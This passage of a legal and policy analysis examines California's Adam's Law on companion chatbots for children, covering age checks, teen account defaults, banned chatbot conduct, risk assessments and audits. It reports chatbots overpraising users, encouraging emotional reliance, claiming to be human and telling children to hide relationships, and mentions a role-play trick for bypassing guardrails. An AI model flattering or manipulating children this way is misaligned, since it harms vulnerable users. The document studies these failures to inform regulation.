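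An operator that doesn't check ages probably still owes these duties. It has no way of excluding children, so it allows them to use its chatbot, and the list may exist only to extend certain protections to adults. The child safety policy must also describe the operator's age checks only "if applicable", which suggests that some operators that don't check ages will still need a policy. An exemption would also be perverse, because it would excuse the companies that know least about how many children they serve.

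But the narrower reading follows the definition's wording more closely, and a company facing penalties would raise it. That reading could also weaken families' right to sue, which depends on a violation of section 21812, not section 21811. A cautious operator will still do the risk assessment.

### A 14-year-old with a phone her parent set up

The system works best when a parent enters a child's birth date while setting up her phone. For example, a father buys his daughter a phone in March 2027 and enters her birth date. When she downloads and opens a chatbot app, the app requests her age bracket and receives "13 to 15". The signal doesn't include her name or birth date. From July, the operator must give her the children's protections, including on its website if she logs in there.

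The signal does not link her account to her father's, so he must link them separately if he wants to change her settings or receive notices. The signal may also go out of date. If he enters her age instead of her birth date, as the act allows, the phone can't calculate when she turns 16. Developers may request a new signal from time to time but don't have to at every login.

If she uses her father's tablet instead, the app will receive his age bracket, because the signal describes the device's main user. AB 1043 does not hold anyone liable for that mistake. The app will treat her as an adult unless she logs in to her own account or the operator has clear evidence that a child is using the tablet.

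### An adult in a browser without an account

Suppose a 35-year-old opens a chatbot's website without logging in. The operator receives no signal, so if it checks ages, it must use the SB 976 standard. It has no history for her, so it can't infer much from her behavior. She will probably have to show her face to a camera, upload an identity document or, if the operator offers one, use a cryptographic proof.

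If she refuses, the operator can't reasonably conclude that she is an adult. It could turn her away or give her the children's version. Section 21811 doesn't expressly allow an operator to combine the two options like this, but doing so is the obvious solution. A prosecutor would have little reason to object to a company that gives more protection to users whose age is uncertain.

If she passes a facial check but has no account, the operator has no obvious place to record the result except her browser, and she may have to repeat the check if she clears her browsing data. An account would prevent the repeat check but make her easier to identify.

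A company that runs both a social network and a chatbot might have to check the same user's age twice. SB 976 allows companies to use age data to comply with other laws, but the draft regulations would only let them use it to comply with the age-check rule. FPF, a privacy think tank, asked the state to make the regulations match the statute. That would be sensible, because a rule meant to protect privacy shouldn't make companies collect the same sensitive data again.

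### An adult who reaches the one-hour limit

Another adult is using a chatbot to edit a novel, on a service that treats every user as a child. The service ends her session after an hour, and she asks the operator to remove the limit.

If an adult uses the app, the operator should be able to lift the limit easily, perhaps before the user reaches it. AB 1043 requires every app developer to request the user's age signal, whichever option the operator chooses under Adam's Law, and a signal in the adult bracket counts as actual knowledge that the user is an adult.

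On the website, she may need stronger proof of age than the adult in the previous example. Adam's Law does not define actual knowledge, and SB 976 treats it as separate from a reasonable determination. An operator that estimates from her face that she is about 35 might meet its duty to check ages but still lack actual knowledge that she is not a child. A cautious operator might therefore require an identity document. Treating every user as a child spares most users an age check, but it could mean that adults who want the full product need stronger proof.

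### How accurate are the estimates?

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) tests facial age estimation software. One test, Challenge 25, measures whether software reliably flags people close to 17 for a further check, according to Biometric Update's *Regula tops NIST facial age estimation benchmark in first appearance*. The main score is the false positive rate, which NIST defines as the share of people below a given age whom the software estimates to be that age or older. As of May 15, 2026, the best rate was 1.7%, give or take one percentage point, according to Biometric Update's *NIST biometric age estimation update show demographic, accuracy gains*. In the first round, in 2024, rates ranged from 4.7% to 35.3%, according to Biometric Update's *Biometric age estimation graduates with high marks from NIST, ACCS*.

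The 1.7% figure depends on the margin between 17 and 25. Software is much worse at telling a 17-year-old from an 18-year-old. Biometric Update's *Latest NIST FATE sees two new algorithms, fresh focus on interocular distance* reports that one of the better results was an average error of 1.71 years, for white men aged 18 to 30 in clear photographs.

Age estimates are less accurate for other groups. Biometric Update's *From phrenology to performance data, UK immigration age estimation debate intensifies* cites British government figures that put the average error for girls from sub-Saharan Africa at 4.6 years. It also reports that an algorithm submitted to NIST in April made more mistakes on people with darker skin and classed most 16-year-olds in border photographs as adults. California's draft would require platforms to take reasonable measures against such differences, and their choice of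 supplier will matter a great deal.

OpenAI estimates users' ages from their behavior and account information. OpenAI's *Our approach to age prediction* (2026) lists the age of the account, the times of day when someone is active, patterns of use and the user's stated age. The help page *Age prediction in ChatGPT* adds general topics of conversation. When the system is unsure of someone's age, ChatGPT applies its teenage settings. An adult misclassified as a teenager can correct the mistake with a live selfie or an identity document, which a company called Persona checks.

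OpenAI's system classed minors as adults about 12% of the time, according to a Wall Street Journal report that The Decoder and Sherwood News summarized in March 2026. OpenAI may have improved it since. The draft regulations give an example of error rates that a platform might publish: no more than 1% for children aged 8 to 13, 2% at 14 and 15, 8% at 16 and 15% at 17. With equal numbers of users at each age from 13 to 17, these average 5.6%, less than half the rate reported for OpenAI. The draft does not make these figures a minimum standard, but OpenAI would have trouble calling 12% reasonable if other methods did much better.

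In October 2026, the Youth AI Safety Institute's *ChatGPT for Teens Risk Assessment* reported that test accounts registered to adults never switched to the teenage version over many days, even when testers said they were 13 and ChatGPT acknowledged it. The institute is part of Common Sense Media and takes some money from AI companies. The test doesn't give an error rate, and its accounts may have lacked the long history that the system relies on, but a child who states her age should be among the easiest to identify.

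Errors that treat adults as teenagers are harder to measure. TechRadar's *ChatGPT’s new age-detection feature is misfiring* describes adults stuck in the teenage version who object to giving up personal information to leave it, but it doesn't show how common these cases are.

### The errors among a million users

Suppose a chatbot has a million users in California, none of whom sends an age signal. The example combines reported rates with some guesses:

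- 100,000 users are aged 13 to 17, with equal numbers at each age, and 900,000 are adults (assumed).
- Behavior prediction classes 12% of children as adults (reported for OpenAI) and 5% of adults as children (assumed).
- Facial software accepts only people who appear to be 25 or older. It wrongly accepts 1.7% of children (NIST's best result for people close to 17) and fails to accept a quarter of adults (assumed).
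- Where an operator uses both, everyone whom the prediction classes as a child takes a selfie, and the errors of the two methods are unrelated (assumed).

| Method | Children treated as adults | Adults treated as children |
|---|---|---|
| Behavior prediction alone | 12,000 | 45,000 |
| Facial check for everyone | 1,700 | 225,000 |
| Behavior prediction, then a facial check for those it classes as children | About 13,500 | About 11,250 |
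| A method that just meets the draft's example rates | 5,600 | No rate given |

Checking every user's face protects children best, but 225,000 adults must then prove their age some other way or accept the children's version. Using the facial check only to correct predictions that a user is a child is much easier on adults, but it does not catch the 12,000 children whom the prediction missed, because they never have to take a selfie. It also lets through about 1,500 more children. An operator could reduce the burden on adults by accepting anyone who appears to be 18, but then many more 16- and 17-year-olds would pass.

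Mistaking a child for an adult does more harm than mistaking an adult for a child. A child in the adult version may lose every new protection in Adam's Law without anyone noticing, while an adult in the children's version will notice the time limit and can complain. It therefore makes sense to accept more errors about adults than about children, within limits.

Age signals would change these numbers more than better cameras would. If 800,000 of the million users sent accurate signals, every figure in the table would fall by about 80%, assuming the other 200,000 had a similar mix of ages. But nobody can yet measure how many teenagers will set up their phones as adults.

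### The privacy objection

Industry and civil liberties groups both object to age checks on privacy grounds. In comments on the draft regulations for SB 976, the trade group CCIA (2026) warned that age checks burden smaller companies and encourage people to hand over identity documents and biometric data, which thieves can steal. EFF expects AB 1043's fines of up to $7,500 per affected child to push operating system providers to verify ages, although the law doesn't require it. That seems less likely under the enacted text, which protects a provider from liability for a wrong age signal if it made a good-faith effort to comply.

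Critics can also argue that Adam's Law doesn't offer a real choice, because few adults would pay for a chatbot that stops after an hour and forgets earlier conversations when a competitor's does neither. They are plainly right about ChatGPT. Treating every user as a child could still suit a homework tutor whose users are nearly all teenagers, or a small website that people use for ten minutes at a time. But most adults who use chatbots heavily will use services that check ages.

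The usual reply is that an age bracket reveals very little. "18 or over" describes most of the population, and AB 1043 restricts sharing the signal. EPIC (2026), a privacy group that has defended SB 976 in court against TikTok, praised the draft regulations for protecting both privacy and speech. Some companies also limit what they collect. OpenAI says it receives only a date of birth or an age prediction, never the selfie or identity document, and that Persona deletes the images within seven days.

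This reply is convincing for app users but less so for web users, who may have to show their faces to a company they have never heard of. Predicting age from behavior requires no camera, but it involves analyzing how people use the chatbot, including what they discuss, and people tell chatbots things they would not tell a social network. OpenAI called its age checks "a privacy compromise for adults" that it considered worthwhile, as quoted in 404 Media's *ChatGPT Will Guess Your Age and Might Require ID for Age Verification*.

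Dropping browsers and websites from AB 1856 may therefore have made privacy worse for chatbot users. A chatbot operator that chooses to check ages needs a way to do so on the web. Without an age signal, many will ask for a face scan or an identity document when knowing which of four age brackets the user falls in would have been enough. EFF still had good reason to worry about a signal that every website could request.

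## What a fifteen-year-old's account must look like

An operator that admits children must give each of them an account with limits that only a parent can change. Imagine Nora, who is 15 and downloads a general-purpose chatbot in September 2027. Her phone sends the app the 13-to-15 age bracket, and the operator attaches that bracket to her new account. Under the chaptered text on GovBuddy, the account must start with four default settings:

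- The chatbot does not use earlier conversations in later ones (persistent conversational memory is off).
- Push notifications are off.
- A single continuous session lasts at most one hour.
- Nora can spend at most two hours a day chatting, counting all the companion chatbots the operator controls.

### A week without a linked parent

On Monday, Nora works on a history essay for an hour and the session ends. The law doesn't define a continuous session, so the operator has to decide how long she must wait before starting another. A two-minute break might satisfy the wording, but it would make the limit nearly pointless.

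On Tuesday, Nora wants to continue Monday's chat. If she were 16, she could, because the law doesn't count a stored conversation as memory when an older teenager chooses to continue it, provided the operator doesn't use it to build a lasting profile of her. The law has no such exception for younger children, which implies that continuing a saved chat does count as memory for Nora. A cautious operator would let her read Monday's chat but not continue it. She could still paste the essay into a new chat, so for homework the rule will mostly be an inconvenience.

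The chatbot can still remember some things about a child, because the definition of memory leaves out information needed to keep her safe, identify her or apply her preferences, including educational settings. So the chatbot can keep explaining algebra at her level. If she writes on Tuesday that she has hurt herself, the operator can also take that into account on Wednesday, which matters because Adam Raine's warning signs built up over months.

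Nora gets no push notifications at any hour. An earlier draft would have blocked them only from midnight to 6 a.m. and during school hours, according to TechNet's letter to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection. The law doesn't define "push notification," so an operator could argue that an email inviting her back isn't one.

On Thursday, she reaches the two-hour limit at five o'clock and has a chemistry test the next morning. The operator can't give her more time, even for schoolwork, because the defaults stay locked when no parent's account is linked. But she can open another company's chatbot, which will have its own two-hour limit. With three companies' chatbots, she could spend six hours a day chatting without any parent changing a setting.

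The law's definition of a parent excludes the parents of emancipated minors, so these teenagers have no parent who can lift any of the restrictions. An emancipated 17-year-old who lives alone and supports herself will apparently have to keep the time limits until she turns 18.

### Why the chatbot has to forget

Josh Golin, the director of Fairplay, called memory one of ChatGPT's "most attachment-driving design features" in an interview quoted in Engadget's *How to set up ChatGPT's parental controls to protect your teen* (2026). In *A Responsive Present, a Shared Past, a Social Other*, Namvarpour, Chang and Razi (2026) found that memory shaped users' boundaries with AI companions and their sense of control. Knowing that the companion was artificial did not protect users from guilt, grief or a sense of obligation. That finding is a reason to limit memory in addition to requiring notices that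 the chatbot is an AI.

If an operator switches off memory for children's accounts on July 1, 2027, a 15-year-old who has confided in the same chatbot for a year may find that it no longer seems to know her. *From Reliance to Overreliance* (2026), a study of AI companionship, found that changes in a companion's behavior could hurt users who had become used to its attention and affection. Operators should warn children before switching memory off, though the law doesn't require it.

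When memory is off, the enacted law bars the chatbot from using old conversations in new ones, but it doesn't require deleting them. A parent who later turns memory on might therefore give the chatbot access to a year of the child's private conversations at once. The June draft would have put children in an "ephemeral mode" that permanently deleted their conversations within 48 hours.

### What a linked parent can change

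If Nora's mother links their accounts, she can change any of the four defaults, for example by allowing three hours on weekends or turning memory on for a long project. Because Nora is under 16, her mother can also shut off her access.

Linking their accounts won't necessarily let her mother read the chats. The law mentions "transparency tools" as one kind of parental control but doesn't require them. OpenAI's *Managing parental controls in ChatGPT* explains that parents can't see a linked teenager's conversations or live activity.

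The table shows how much OpenAI still has to change by comparing the settings listed on that help page for linked teenagers in fall 2026 with what the law will require for Nora.

| Feature | ChatGPT, fall 2026 | Nora's account under Adam's Law |
|---|---|---|
| Memory | On where available, though off by default in some regions | Off unless a parent turns it on |
| Session length | No limit listed | One hour unless a parent changes it |
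| Daily use | No total listed; parents can block chosen hours | Two hours unless a parent changes it |
| Parent's power to end access | Blocked hours, but no full shutoff listed | Full shutoff while she is under 16 |
| Use of chats to improve models | On | Only where necessary for a permitted purpose |

OpenAI lets either person unlink the accounts at any time and notifies the parent if the teenager does it. Under Adam's Law, unlinking can't give Nora more time than the defaults allow, because an unlinked account must go back to them. But it might free her from stricter limits or a shutoff set by her mother. Similarly, according to OpenAI's page, unlinking removes a parent's block on its health feature. A shutoff that a 15-year-old can undo in seconds hardly gives a parent "the ability to disable access", so operators will probably have to keep it in place after a child unlinks. The June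 draft would have required prompt notice to a parent whenever a child changed or disabled a control, but the enacted law doesn't.

The law also doesn't explain how an operator should check that the linked adult is a parent. On ChatGPT, a teenager can send the invitation and label the recipient as a parent or guardian, and the steps Engadget lists include no proof of the relationship. Nora could invite a 19-year-old friend, who could then lift every limit. Some check seems necessary because the law allows only a parent to change the defaults, but demanding birth certificates would discourage many real parents from linking.

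Operators must actively promote these controls through reminders, updates and tutorials. That is easy once a parent has linked an account, but before then the operator may be able to reach the parent only through the child.

### What changes at 16

Nora turns 16 in December. Once the app receives her new age bracket, she can continue saved chats, and the operator no longer has to give her mother a way to shut off access. The notification setting and the time limits stay the same, and her mother can still adjust the limits. The law sets no minimum, so her mother might come close to shutting off access by allowing five minutes a day.

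The operator may also turn memory on by default at 16 if it has effective guardrails. These can include controls that stop memory from reinforcing or extending past conversations on topics the operator considers risky for children, or research-backed technical limits, such as those on long conversations. If Nora discussed extreme dieting at 15, her chatbot shouldn't bring up her target weight when she asks for a lunch recipe at 16.

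That guardrail could be harmful if an operator made the chatbot forget everything Nora had said about suicide, because it would then treat each new mention as the first. The safety exception in the definition of memory lets the operator use those earlier messages to protect her, even though the chatbot shouldn't use them to bring the subject up again.

### What the chatbot should not say

The operator must take "reasonable measures" to stop the chatbot from doing 14 things with a child. They fall into five groups:

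- **Danger:** encouraging self-harm, suicidal thoughts, narcotics, alcohol, disordered eating, or physical or severe emotional harm to others.
- **Sex and romance:** engaging in obscene or sexual abuse material, depicting the child or anyone else in it, or expressing or simulating romantic interest in the child.
- **Health:** trying to diagnose or treat the child, unless the chatbot is a federally regulated medical product, or discouraging her from taking health or safety concerns to a professional or suitable adult.
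- **False closeness:** claiming to be human, sentient, conscious or capable of emotion; claiming a special understanding of the child; encouraging her to rely on it for emotional support; or praising her out of proportion to the context.
- **More use and spending:** discouraging breaks, suggesting that she needs to return often, asking for gifts or purchases to maintain the relationship, showing her prohibited advertising, or encouraging her to evade parental controls or hide her use.

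The wording leaves some gaps. "Narcotics" in its narrow legal sense means drugs such as opioids and cocaine, so a chatbot that encouraged Nora to vape might not break this rule. The California State Senate press release describes the list as covering manipulation that promotes isolation from friends and family, but no item bans that directly. A chatbot that told Nora her friends were shallow would break the rule only if it also did something on the list, such as claiming to understand her in a way they never could.

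A parent can't waive any of these rules, because they aren't default settings. OpenAI currently lets some parents turn off a filter that reduces content such as romantic role-play and extreme beauty ideals. Its other protections for teenagers stay on, and from July they will have to meet these rules even when that filter is off.

Much of the list resembles what OpenAI already promises. *Introducing ChatGPT for Teens* (2026) says the chatbot should not use romantic language with teenagers, encourage emotional dependence or imply that it has feelings. Some violations are easy to recognize. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection quoted a letter in which 42 state attorneys general described what bots had told children. Some bots claimed to be real people who felt abandoned, and some told children to hide romantic relationships from their parents.

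### Three harder conversations

Suppose Nora writes to the chatbot late on Sunday that her grandmother has died, that she can't stop crying and that she doesn't want to wake anyone. The chatbot can say it is sorry, ask what her grandmother was like and suggest that her mother might want to be woken. "I'm sorry" is a conventional phrase that a court would be unlikely to treat as a claim to have emotions. "It hurts me to see you like this" is much closer to such a claim. *From Reliance to Overreliance* describes a chatbot whose expressions of care may have reinforced a participant's reliance on their romantic relationship with it. A chatbot that behaved this way with a child could break the rules on both romance and emotional reliance.

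Comforting Nora once doesn't encourage her to rely on the chatbot, but telling her to come back whenever she feels sad probably does. A harder case is if she returns every night for three weeks and gets a kind, sensible reply each time. No single reply breaks the rule, but she may be coming to depend on the chatbot. Having memory off by default should make attachment less likely, but it also means the chatbot can't detect the pattern unless the operator treats it as safety information.

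In the second conversation, Nora writes that she loses things, can't concentrate and wonders whether she has ADHD. The chatbot can explain what ADHD is, mention that poor sleep can cause similar problems and suggest that she ask her mother about seeing a doctor. If it says that she almost certainly has ADHD and should try a particular supplement, it is attempting to diagnose and treat her. Advice to rest a sprained ankle falls between the two. It is literally treatment, but any school nurse would say the same, and a rule that stopped a chatbot from saying it would make children less safe.

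In the third conversation, Nora writes that her stepfather hits her and checks her phone, and asks how to hide the chat from him. The law bars encouraging or instructing a child to "conceal usage", but it also lets a chatbot give age-appropriate information about abuse. That exception clearly covers giving her an abuse hotline number and advising her to speak to a teacher, but it may not cover instructions for deleting the conversation. The safest reply for the operator may be to suggest that she call the hotline from school, which protects her without explaining how to hide anything. It would be perverse to penalize an operator for helping her hide the chat from the man who is hitting her, and the legislature should have explicitly ruled that out.

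### What "reasonable measures" requires

A chatbot built on a language model can answer the same question differently each time, and no operator can read every possible reply in advance. OpenAI's *Introducing parental controls* says guardrails are "not foolproof and can be bypassed". One bad reply therefore shouldn't prove a violation by itself, but it would still be evidence, especially if the operator had never tested for that kind of reply or had ignored complaints about it.

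The law doesn't define reasonable measures. They would presumably include training the model to avoid the listed conduct, filtering its replies, testing it in long conversations and correcting failures after release. Testers should repeat each conversation many times, because a single good result shows little about how often the chatbot will fail. They should also try the obvious tricks, such as asking the chatbot, as a child, to play her boyfriend "for a story".

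*Open Benchmark of AI Impact on Humans (ImpactBench)* (Archiwaranguprok, Kirkland and colleagues, 2026) tested ten leading models in 48,540 simulated conversations with teenagers and adults. The models avoided the harmful behavior in only 53.1% of the relevant evaluations. The simulated users pressed the models toward bad behavior, and the harms ranged far beyond California's list, so the result doesn't mean that a teenager would get a harmful reply in half of her chats. Another language model did the scoring, and expert reviewers agreed with it 83.3% of the time. Even with these limits, the result makes it hard for an operator to assume that a good general-purpose model is safe for children without further work.

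The acceptable failure rate should depend on the harm. If a chatbot sends teenagers ten million replies a day, a failure rate of one in 10,000 means 1,000 bad replies a day. That rate would be very good for excessive compliments but terrible for encouraging self-harm. Operators should also have to keep up with one another, because a competitor's much lower failure rate is good evidence that the operator could have done better.

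### How to measure flattery

The rule on flattery looks like the hardest to test, because the same compliment can be fair to one person and absurd to another. Vennemeyer, Duong and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic Praise*, turn that problem into a calculation:

excess praise = praise given − praise warranted (or zero, if the result is negative)

A language model first scores the praise in each sentence of a reply. How much praise is warranted depends on how good the user's work is compared with what you would expect from them. Enthusiasm is fine when a five-year-old solves a simple sum but excessive when an engineer does.

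Measuring how far praise exceeds what the work warrants is close to the law's own test of praise "disproportionate to the context". Suppose Nora shares a poem that is about average for her age, which might warrant praise of 0.3 on some scale. A reply that points out one good image and suggests cutting a verse might score 0.3, an excess of zero. A reply that calls her one of the most original voices of her generation might score 1.5, an excess of 1.2.

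Vennemeyer and colleagues found excessive praise in 12.0% of replies from Claude Sonnet 4.6, 15.1% from GPT-5.4 and 32.3% from DeepSeek V4 Flash. Children will be using newer models by July 2027, but the pattern is useful for designing tests. GPT-5.4 almost never overpraised in chemistry or economics, but did so in 53.9% of replies about moral reasoning. Adding "What do you think?" to a message, as a teenager might when sharing a poem, raised its rate from 7.1% to 15.2%. The models also adjusted their praise too little to what each message deserved, giving the least deserving messages much more than they warranted and the most deserving less than they warranted.

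Someone still has to decide how much praise is warranted. When two teachers, each with more than 30 years in the classroom, judged the same replies, they agreed only moderately (0.58 on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is no better than chance). The method matched their judgments better than directly asking a language model whether the praise was excessive. It can help an operator compare versions of a chatbot and catch gross flattery, but it can't show a court where the legal limit lies.

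The enacted rule also misses sycophantic agreement, which Vennemeyer and colleagues distinguish from praise. If Nora insists that all her friends secretly hate her and the chatbot agrees, it has endorsed her belief without flattering her. The June draft covered replies that validated a child's preferences or desires in order to keep her engaged, which might have included this one. The enacted rule is easier to apply but covers less of the problem.

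### Advertising and data

Nora's chatbot may still show her ads. The law bans ads based on what she does on other companies' websites and apps, and ads in a chat that use her personal information to target her. It allows age-appropriate contextual ads based on her age, approximate location, device and any interest in goods or services she expresses during the session. The operator must label the ads clearly and may not use that information to build a profile of her.

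If she asks on Saturday which running shoes suit beginners, the operator can show her a labeled shoe ad in that session. It can't save her interest and show her the ad on Tuesday. If she writes that she hates her skin, she has expressed distress but no interest in a product, so an acne cream ad should be off limits. The case is less clear if she asks what gets rid of acne. The chatbot may recommend products when she explicitly asks for them, but the law doesn't require it to tell her whether the operator profits from the recommendation, unless the recommendation is itself an ad.

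The operator may not sell Nora's personal information, even with her mother's consent. It may use or share that information only when necessary to provide or maintain a service she requested, protect safety and security, or meet legal obligations, or when the law specifically authorizes another use.

The most important dispute is whether operators may train future models on Nora's chats. OpenAI's setting that allows this is on by default for teenagers. The Center for AI and Digital Policy asked for an explicit ban, but the law doesn't contain one. Training on Nora's personal information seems unnecessary in most cases, because the chatbot can answer her questions without learning from them, though an operator could argue that training helps to maintain the service. Operators have a stronger case under the safety exception for training that reduces dangerous replies. They may also try to remove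 identifying details first, which is difficult with conversations this personal.

The law bans dark patterns only in the features and controls that it requires. It defines a dark pattern as a design choice that substantially impairs a user's autonomy or choice. An operator can't hide the time limit behind six menus or make the button for lifting it much larger than the button for keeping it. A counter that rewards Nora for visiting 30 days in a row is probably outside this ban, although a chatbot that urged her not to break her streak would be suggesting that she needs to return often. The Center for AI and Digital Policy asked for a ban on unpredictable rewards meant to increase children's use, but the law doesn't include one.

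### Testing the controls with children and parents

Children and parents must be able to find, understand and use the safety features. By January 1, 2028, and every two years after that, operators must test this with representative samples of both groups and document the related design decisions. The June draft would have required annual tests.

The test addresses a weakness in the controls. Engadget found nearly a dozen settings for a linked teenager and warned that parents unfamiliar with ChatGPT might have trouble finding them. Parents can change some of those settings by asking ChatGPT, but they have to set blocked hours in a menu. A useful test would give parents ordinary tasks, such as allowing an extra half hour on Saturdays, and record how many succeed without help. Because enthusiasts would find almost any menu easy, the test would also need to include parents who rarely use chatbots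 and parents who don't read English well.

The law sets no pass mark for the test and doesn't require operators to publish the results. But the duty to provide a usable interface doesn't depend on the test and begins in July 2027, before the first test is due. If half the parents in an operator's own study couldn't find the time limit, the operator would have trouble arguing that its controls were clear.

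## Releasing a new chatbot: risk assessments and audits

From July 1, 2027, a company that wants to offer children a new chatbot must first study how the chatbot could harm them and record its findings. Suppose a company with $2 billion in yearly revenue plans to launch a chatbot in October 2027 that speaks aloud, helps high school students with homework and asks how their day went. Under the chaptered text on GovBuddy, the company must complete a risk assessment before the launch, and an outside auditor must check its controls by 2029. *California Leads the Way With New Slate of AI Bills* (Tobey, Carr and Atleson, 2026) describes Adam's Law as the only US companion chatbot law that requires both risk assessments and outside audits.

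### Before the launch

The assessment has to deal with each of the four covered harms. For the study companion, the company might test:

- **Physical or financial harm:** whether the chatbot ever encourages self-harm, or presses a student to pay for an upgrade.
- **Severe psychological harm:** whether a lonely student who talks to it every night comes to depend on it.
- **Privacy intrusion:** whether it draws out intimate details about a student's family that it doesn't need.
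- **Unlawful discrimination:** whether it gives some students worse help because of their race, sex or disability.

The company must summarize its results and describe its methods. It must cite the public benchmarks and research it consulted and describe any tests of its own. It must also describe any child safety organization, expert or researcher that it consulted in developing new tests, but the law doesn't require it to consult anyone.

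If the company ran only public benchmarks, it must justify not doing more. This rule is sensible because a public benchmark usually tests a model in standard conversations, not the study companion's voice, its instructions or the effect of talking to it for weeks. Developers can also train a model to do well on a test they have seen. But the law sets no standard for the justification, so a company might try to satisfy the requirement with one sentence saying that the public tests were adequate.

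The company must then take and document reasonable measures to reduce every risk it identified. A less thorough assessment may find fewer risks to reduce, but a careless one would not be "comprehensive", as the law requires. The company can launch without getting anyone's approval or showing the assessment to anyone outside the company.

The law sets no minimum testing time, so it would not by itself have prevented the one-week schedule that the Raines allege for GPT-4o.

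The June draft was more specific. It would have required operators to assess how risks differ by age, what is known about children's vulnerabilities, and data from actual use, according to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection. In a letter to senators, *SB 1119 (Padilla) Companion Chatbots* (2026), the California Chamber of Commerce's coalition asked how a company could have data from actual use before launching a chatbot. That was a fair question about new chatbots, but a modified chatbot already has users. The legislature dropped the whole list, including the part about age, to which this objection did not apply.

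The coalition also warned that companies would write less candid assessments if they had to publish them. The enacted law lets companies keep the assessments private. But a family suing a company might still obtain one through the court, so the company's lawyers will have a reason to prefer bland wording.

### What the public will see

Parents will get a child safety policy instead, which the company must post on its website and keep accurate. The policy must describe in general terms how the chatbot is designed to prevent the covered harms and, if applicable, how it responds when it detects one. It must also explain how the company:

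- identifies users who are likely to be children, and what it does when it finds one;
- complies with the limits on data and advertising;
- handles the default settings and crises;
- tries to stop the chatbot from saying the things it should not say to a child.

The policy doesn't have to include test results, so a parent may learn that the company tests whether the chatbot encourages self-harm, but not that it failed one test in 50.

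### Which updates need a new assessment

The enacted law requires a new risk assessment only before an operator releases a new chatbot or a substantially modified one. A substantial modification is a new version, new release or other update that "materially changes its functionality or performance". The law does not require a yearly assessment, though GovBuddy's summary above the text still describes one, as the earlier drafts did.

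Large companies change their chatbots constantly, and most of those changes should not count as substantial modifications. Correcting a menu is not one, but replacing the underlying model or giving a text chatbot a voice almost certainly is. Changes to a model's hidden instructions are easier to overlook. The alleged 2024 instruction that ChatGPT stay in conversations about self-harm would have taken only a few sentences and no new model, but it is the kind of change that clearly alters how a chatbot performs when a child is in danger.

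Twenty minor updates in a year may leave the study companion quite different from the chatbot the company assessed, even if no single update was material. The law doesn't specify which version to compare an update with. The sensible choice is the last version the company assessed, because otherwise a company could avoid the duty by making a large change in small steps.

If a startup builds its chatbot on another company's model, the chatbot may change overnight when the supplier updates the model. The startup should therefore choose a supplier that lets it stay on the old version until it has assessed the new one.

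The law has no exception for emergencies. Suppose the company discovers that the study companion has been giving dangerous advice about dieting, and the only good fix materially changes its replies. Read literally, the law requires a risk assessment before the company releases the fix. A prosecutor would be foolish to punish the company for acting quickly, but the legislature could have let companies release urgent safety fixes first and assess them afterward.

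Dropping the yearly requirement won't reduce the work for every company. One that substantially modifies its chatbot every month could have to do 12 assessments a year, although a single assessment can cover a set of comparable chatbots. If a company never changes its chatbot, it may not have to do any, even if a serious problem emerges after years of use.

If a chatbot is already on the market before July 1, 2027, the company apparently won't need a risk assessment until it substantially modifies the chatbot. Turning off memory and adding time limits for children, as the law requires from that date, might count as a substantial modification, but a company could make those changes in June, before the assessment requirement starts. It would still have to give children all the law's other protections from July 1.

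### The outside audit

An operator's first child safety audit is due by January 1, 2029, or before it first makes the chatbot publicly available, whichever is later. The study companion will therefore have been on the market for up to 15 months before its first audit is due. Further audits follow every two years. The operator also needs an audit before releasing a substantial modification if its own risk assessment shows an increased risk to children.

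That last rule gives the operator a reason not to find an increased risk, because finding one means paying for an audit and delaying the release. The next regular auditor might notice a dishonest assessment, but by then children could have been using the update for nearly two years.

The auditor must have access to all the documentation reasonably necessary for the audit. The operator may impose security rules, such as making the auditor read documents on its premises or restricting notes. The operator must keep the documents while the chatbot is in use and for five years afterward.

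The audit covers the operator's internal controls, processes and systems. The auditor's report must describe:

- the policies meant to meet each requirement of the law;
- the measures taken against covered harms, and how the operator tested whether they work;
- the controls behind the crisis protocol, the children's settings and the limits on data and advertising;
- any material departure from the law, with an explanation;
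- whether the operator has put senior staff in charge of these controls and given them real authority.

The law gives the auditor a right to documents but no express right to test the chatbot. A good auditor would want to spend a few days talking to the study companion as a 14-year-old would, and a company with nothing to hide should agree. If it refuses, the auditor may have to rely on the company's own test records.

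Few people will read the full report. Within 30 business days of receiving it, the operator must send the Attorney General a summary covering the five subjects above. A responsible officer must confirm that the summary is accurate, but not under penalty of perjury. Within 90 days, the operator must post a high-level summary on its website. The Attorney General can obtain the full report only "for cause", a term the law doesn't define. The operator may redact trade secrets and private information from it. Complaints from parents should count as cause, and so should a summary that discloses a departure from the law.

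The Attorney General must keep the report confidential but can use it in enforcement. The Senate Judiciary Committee's *AB 2023 (Wicks)* (2026), an analysis of the bill's Assembly counterpart, says the report is confidential to protect proprietary information. That justifies redactions, but it doesn't justify letting companies write the only public accounts of their audits.

### AB 1405 and the two versions of the audit section

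The act contains two versions of section 21814, the audit section. The second should apply because Newsom has signed AB 1405 (StateScoop, *Newsom signs legislation establishing framework for third party AI auditors*, 2026), which takes effect on January 1, 2027, under the usual rule.

Only the first version contains its own rules for auditors. The second leaves them to AB 1405, which sets up a state registry of AI auditors. The text on CalMatters shows the main differences between the versions.

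| Subject | First version, without AB 1405 | Second version, with AB 1405 |
|---|---|---|
| Financial ties | Neither side may have a financial interest in the other | No interest or relationship reasonably expected to impair independence |
| Payment | May not depend on the result | Reasonable pay allowed; no express ban on tying it to the result |
| Former employees of the operator | No specific rule | May not audit work they were responsible for in the past 12 months |
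| Lead auditor's signature | Certifies the results under penalty of perjury | Confirms that the audit followed AB 1405 |
| Weaknesses in the audit | Report describes the method and the information reviewed | Report lists what the auditor could not assess, and suggests fixes for deficiencies |
| Accountants | Same rules as other auditors | May follow their own professional standards instead |

The official digest at the head of Adam's Law mentions the perjury certification, which is in the version that should not apply. AB 1405's requirement to list gaps in the evidence is an improvement, but the operator's summary to the Attorney General doesn't have to include those gaps.

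Auditors will do most of the work for the first child safety audits in 2028, before AB 1405's independence rules apply to them. Those rules cover registered auditors, and the state will start issuing registration numbers on January 1, 2029, which is also the deadline for the first audits. The second version of section 21814 has no independence rules of its own. Adam's Law defines a child safety audit as the work of an "independent third-party auditor", and accountants have their own professional rules. But for other auditors in the first round, the companies that hire them will largely decide what "independent" means.

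### A large company and a small one

Operators with less than $500 million in revenue the previous year are exempt from audits until 2032. Suppose a second company, with $200 million in revenue, launches a similar study companion in the same month as the first. The larger company receives its first audit report on December 1, 2028. In March 2030, both companies release an update that gives older teenagers' chatbots a memory, and both find that it increases the risk to children.

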